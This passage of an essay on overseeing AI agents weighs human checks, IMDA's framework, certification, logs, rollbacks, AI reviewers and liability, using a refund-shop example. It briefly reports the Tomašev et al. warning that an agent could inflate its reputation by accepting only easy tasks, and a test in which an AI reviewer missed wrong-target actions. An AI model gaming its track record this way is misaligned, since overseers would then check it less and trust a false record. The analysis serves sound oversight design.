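Green argues that a human check can make a bad system acceptable without making it safe. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores it knew to be imperfect because the judges could use their discretion. If they use it badly, the safeguard fails but the software stays in use. The agency and the vendor can also blame the official who made the final decision. A Cigna doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds was in a similar position, since the signatures helped satisfy the law and put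 the doctor's name on the decisions.

Green instead proposes *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human check works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Without evidence that people could oversee the algorithm, the agency would have to leave it out of the decision.

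The refund shop could gather evidence on the clerk's oversight by inserting 200 refunds it knows to be wrong, including some with the wrong kettle, among the cases she is asked to approve. At one minute each, checking them would take her a little over three hours, and the shop could estimate her miss rate to within about seven percentage points. If she missed most of them, the shop would have to give her more time, move the check to the matching step or stop claiming that she provides oversight.

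Green's evidence may not apply equally to all work. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a judge can't look up the way a clerk can look up which kettle a customer returned. But the London police also had something to compare and still did badly. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of their software's errors, so some human checks do work.

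Public approval would be slow, and it has no obvious equivalent in a private company that updates its agent every month. Officials and vendors have reason to oppose it because it could stop a project they have already paid for. Green's criticism is also limited to human judgment at the moment of a decision, so it doesn't cover later audits of randomly chosen cases, which could supply the kind of evidence Green wants.

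### Putting people where errors matter most

In its framework for AI agents, Singapore's IMDA recommends that companies require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment, and when an agent does something unusual. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For risky actions, companies can require reviewers to justify their decisions in writing, and the agent shouldn't be able to proceed if no reviewer is available.

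The shop could follow IMDA's framework whether its clerk reviews every refund or almost none. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions, so its advice seems to call for bringing the clerk back for every refund. But one of its levels of autonomy requires approval only for payments above a set amount.

In a case study in the framework, Dayos, a business software company, decided how much human oversight to require for each type of internal IT request by scoring how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

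Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study doesn't give error rates, so it isn't evidence that the tiers work. Dayos classes password resets and access requests as fully reversible, but if the agent gives access to an impostor, that person may copy data before the company revokes it.

Asking whether review is realistic can also mislead a firm, because the answer depends partly on how many reviewers it employs. A company that has cut its reviewers could conclude that review is no longer feasible.

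Applying these questions, the refund shop would probably let the agent make small payments and audit them afterwards, because the shop bears the loss from a $20 overpayment and can sometimes recover it. Refusals and underpayments warrant human review more often, because the customer bears those errors and they won't show up in the shop's accounts.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence about when it involves its user, and the certifier would test it. One test, which can take up to five rounds, starts with no human help and adds help until the agent passes a set share of tasks. The certificate would have to be renewed for each new tool or environment, so frequent updates could become expensive. Nobody has tested whether certificates reduce errors.

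A certificate might also miss the most important change in the refund shop, a higher approval threshold. If the agent is certified for the approver level, in which a person signs off on consequential actions, the shop could raise the threshold from $50 to $5,000 without leaving that level. The certificate would have to specify the threshold as well.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes *contract-first decomposition*, under which a firm delegates a task only if it can verify the result precisely. If it can't, it divides the task into smaller parts until it can verify each one.

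The finished $60 refund looks correct, so the shop would have to divide the job further. The agent could first list every order that fits the customer's request, and a simple program could compare the list with the purchase history. If there is exactly one match, the agent continues. If there are two kettles, a clerk asks the customer which one they are returning. If 3% of requests have more than one match and each takes a minute to resolve, the clerk spends half an hour per 1,000 refunds, compared with 17 hours when the clerk approves every decision.

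Putting a person at the step where an error occurs requires someone to foresee the ambiguity that causes it. Some work also can't be divided into steps that can be checked separately. For example, every paragraph of a business plan may be accurate even though the plan is a bad idea.

Tomašev and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, also want oversight to depend on an agent's record. An agent with little trust would face mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of its transactions, while one with a good reputation would work with little intervention. They warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. A related problem is that an agent whose errors nobody notices will earn a good record, and the firm will then check it less. The firm could avoid this by basing the record only on cases that an auditor chose at random.

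Their framework is a design, and they didn't test it on a working business. They acknowledge that negotiating, monitoring and verifying add overhead, which may outweigh the value of short and unimportant tasks.

### Making checks cheaper and errors easier to undo

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes tools and shared rules outside an AI agent that would make the agent's work easier to trace, interrupt and reverse. The paper compares these with traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without changing the drivers.

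A *log*, or record of the agent's actions, is the simplest example. If the log shows that the agent found two kettle orders and chose the $60 one, an auditor can see the problem without repeating the search. Suppose this cuts the time needed to audit a refund from five minutes to one. The shop can then audit 10% of refunds in the time it used to take to audit 2%. If five in 1,000 refunds are wrong, the chance that the audit includes at least one rises from about 10% to 41%.

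An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of an agent and can link to information such as its certificates. *Identity binding* connects the agent to a person or company that can answer for it. If customers began sending their own agents to request refunds, the shop could use both to trace 500 false requests to whoever was behind them. They don't help a clerk decide whether an individual refund is right, and an ID is useful only if other firms' systems recognise it. Identification also raises privacy concerns, though Chan and colleagues point out that a firm could hide the person's identity from everyone except authorised parties.

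*Rollbacks* undo an action after it has taken effect. They make later audits more useful, because the auditor can correct the individual error as well as the process. Chan and colleagues expect some merchants to resist rollbacks because demand is harder to predict when customers' agents may later undo their orders. They suggest that governments might have to intervene, as the United States did when it gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent card charges. Rollbacks can't undo some harms, such as physical injury.

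Rollbacks can also make a firm less careful. If a rollback recovers half of each $500 loss, the average harm falls from $5 to $2.50 per case and the firm's share falls from $1 to $0.50. The firm has even less reason to pay $2 for a check, although the check would still prevent $2.50 of harm. Dropping the check would make sense for society only if rollbacks recovered more than 60% of each loss, because the check would then prevent less than $2 of harm. Chan and colleagues suggest charging users a premium, or making them pay part of each loss, so they still have a reason to supervise.

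A *spending limit* can sometimes replace the check. If the agent can't lose more than $100 on any one case, a 1% error rate costs at most $1 per case on average, so a $2 check isn't worth its price, even to society as a whole. There also has to be a limit on total losses, because an agent that makes the same $100 mistake 1,000 times loses $100,000.

IMDA's framework gives the example of Terminal 3, a company based in Hong Kong, where the head of human resources authorises the payroll agent each month. The authorisation specifies which employees' records the agent may use and caps the total transfer at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. One decision by a person thus limits the whole batch. But the cap wouldn't stop the agent from paying one employee too much and another too little if the total stayed under it. The company's other controls would have to catch that.

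The refund shop could combine these tools. Limits on each refund and on the daily total would prevent large losses, a log would make audits quick, and a delay of a few hours before each payment would give someone time to cancel it. Customers would wait slightly longer for their refunds, which competitors might use against the shop.

These tools are at different stages of development. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour is less mature. Shops and other firms can use limits and logs now, without waiting for a common standard. Vendors have a reason to offer some of these controls, which make agents more usable, but Chan and colleagues warn that vendors may not offer controls over activities they profit from, such as purchases or advertising.

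### When AI may check AI

The cheapest reviewer is often another AI system. Chan and colleagues accept that a trusted automated system could replace a human reviewer, especially when there are many warnings to review, and that AI may eventually be better than people at finding problems. But a more capable AI reviewer costs more to run, so a firm may choose a weaker one to save money.

Suppose an AI review costs $0.10 per case and prevents 60% of the losses in the example at the start. It saves the firm $0.60 per case, so the firm has a reason to keep it even if no law requires it. The net benefit to society is $2.90 per case, almost as much as the $3 from a human check that prevents every loss. The AI review leaves $2 of harm per case, so adding a $2 human check would bring no net benefit.

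That calculation depends on the 60% figure, which a firm needs to support with evidence from its own work. The firm should test the AI reviewer on known errors of the kind that occur in that work, and require it to do at least as well as people under their normal workload. Anthropic's auto mode did better than paid testers at catching obviously dangerous commands, but in another test it missed most actions aimed at the wrong target. Similarly, a shop that tested its reviewer only with fake $10,000 refunds would learn little about whether it catches ordinary errors involving kettles.

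The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the agent, such as the purchase history that shows the second kettle. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents in a network are more likely to fail together if they are too similar, which is another reason to use a reviewer from a different developer.

An AI reviewer has to be able to stop an action before it takes effect, unless the firm can reliably reverse the action. People should also re-examine a random sample of cases, including ones the reviewer approved, because checking only rejected cases can't reveal the errors it let through. If nobody can establish the right answer even with more time, as with some long-term business decisions, the firm can't measure the reviewer's accuracy and shouldn't rely on it where a mistake would be unacceptable.

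### Making the firm pay

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In the example, this raises the firm's average cost of errors from $1 to $5 per case, so the firm now pays $2 for a check that saves it $5. A regulator doesn't need to design the check, and the firm can use a spending limit or an AI reviewer instead if either prevents the same harm for less.

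Under the more common rule of *negligence*, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. This can lead to the same choice, since a court could find it unreasonable to skip a $2 check that prevents $5 of harm. But the court would have to estimate the check's cost and the harm it prevents, and the firm knows far more about both. A firm might also escape liability by showing that a person signed every case.

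Liability works only if victims notice the harm and claim compensation. Suppose the firm directly bears 20% of the losses, as before, and must reimburse the rest only when victims claim. If victims claim for a quarter of those remaining losses, errors cost the firm $2 per case, the same as the check. Claims could be rarer than that if patients' appeals are any guide, since patients or their doctors appealed only 18% of the Medicare Advantage denials described earlier. At that rate, errors would cost the firm $1.72 per case, so it would still drop the check. A court could make up for the missing claims by awarding more than the actual loss, and in this example about 1.4 times the loss would be enough.

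Strict liability wouldn't require the refund shop to put a person at any particular step. The shop would have to repay every customer it underpaid, perhaps with an additional sum for the trouble, but could choose how to prevent such errors. If few customers noticed that $20 was missing, requiring the shop to search its records and automatically repay everyone it had underpaid would help customers more than a right to sue.

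A small firm may also be unable to pay for a large accident, so the threat of full liability does little to deter it. Compulsory *insurance* would ensure that victims receive compensation, and an insurer that can observe the firm's checks will charge less if they are good. In the example, the insurer could charge about $5 per case without a check and almost nothing with one, so the firm would save $3 per case after paying for the check.

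If the insurer can't observe the checks, it has to charge careful and careless firms the same. A careful firm would then pay for its own checks and for other firms' errors, which would soon give it a reason to stop checking. Chan and colleagues suggest that records of how often overseers reject an agent's actions could help insurers set prices, but a low rejection rate doesn't show that overseers are reading what they approve.

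Insurers and regulators therefore need audits. An auditor could run the same test as the refund shop, with 200 known errors. At $2 per check, this would cost $400 in reviewers' time, plus the work of preparing the cases. A firm with 100,000 cases a year gains $100,000 a year by dropping the check, since it saves $2 and loses $1 on each case. If an audit has a 10% chance of catching the firm in any year, the penalty has to exceed $1 million to make checking more profitable. More frequent audits would allow a smaller penalty.

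There is little direct evidence yet of how liability changes firms' use of agents. Zillow closed its house-buying business after losing money on homes priced by its algorithm, which at least shows that a firm reacts when it bears the losses from errors. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's false refund policy, but a single small payment gives an airline little reason to check every answer.

Firms that use agents have an obvious reason to oppose strict liability, but they also have a good argument against it, which is that they would pay for all the harm and might not receive all the benefit. Suppose that, per case, an agent saves a shop $1 and saves its customers $6 worth of waiting, but errors that no affordable check could prevent cost customers $4. The agent is worth having, but a shop that must pay the $4 will switch it off unless it can charge customers for the time saved.

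Firms and vendors will also disagree about which of them should pay. The shop can't inspect the vendor's model, and the vendor may not see the shop's records or know its approval threshold. IMDA advises companies to settle such responsibilities in their contracts. A customer who lost $20 isn't a party to that contract, so she needs to be able to claim from the shop, which can then try to recover the money from the vendor.
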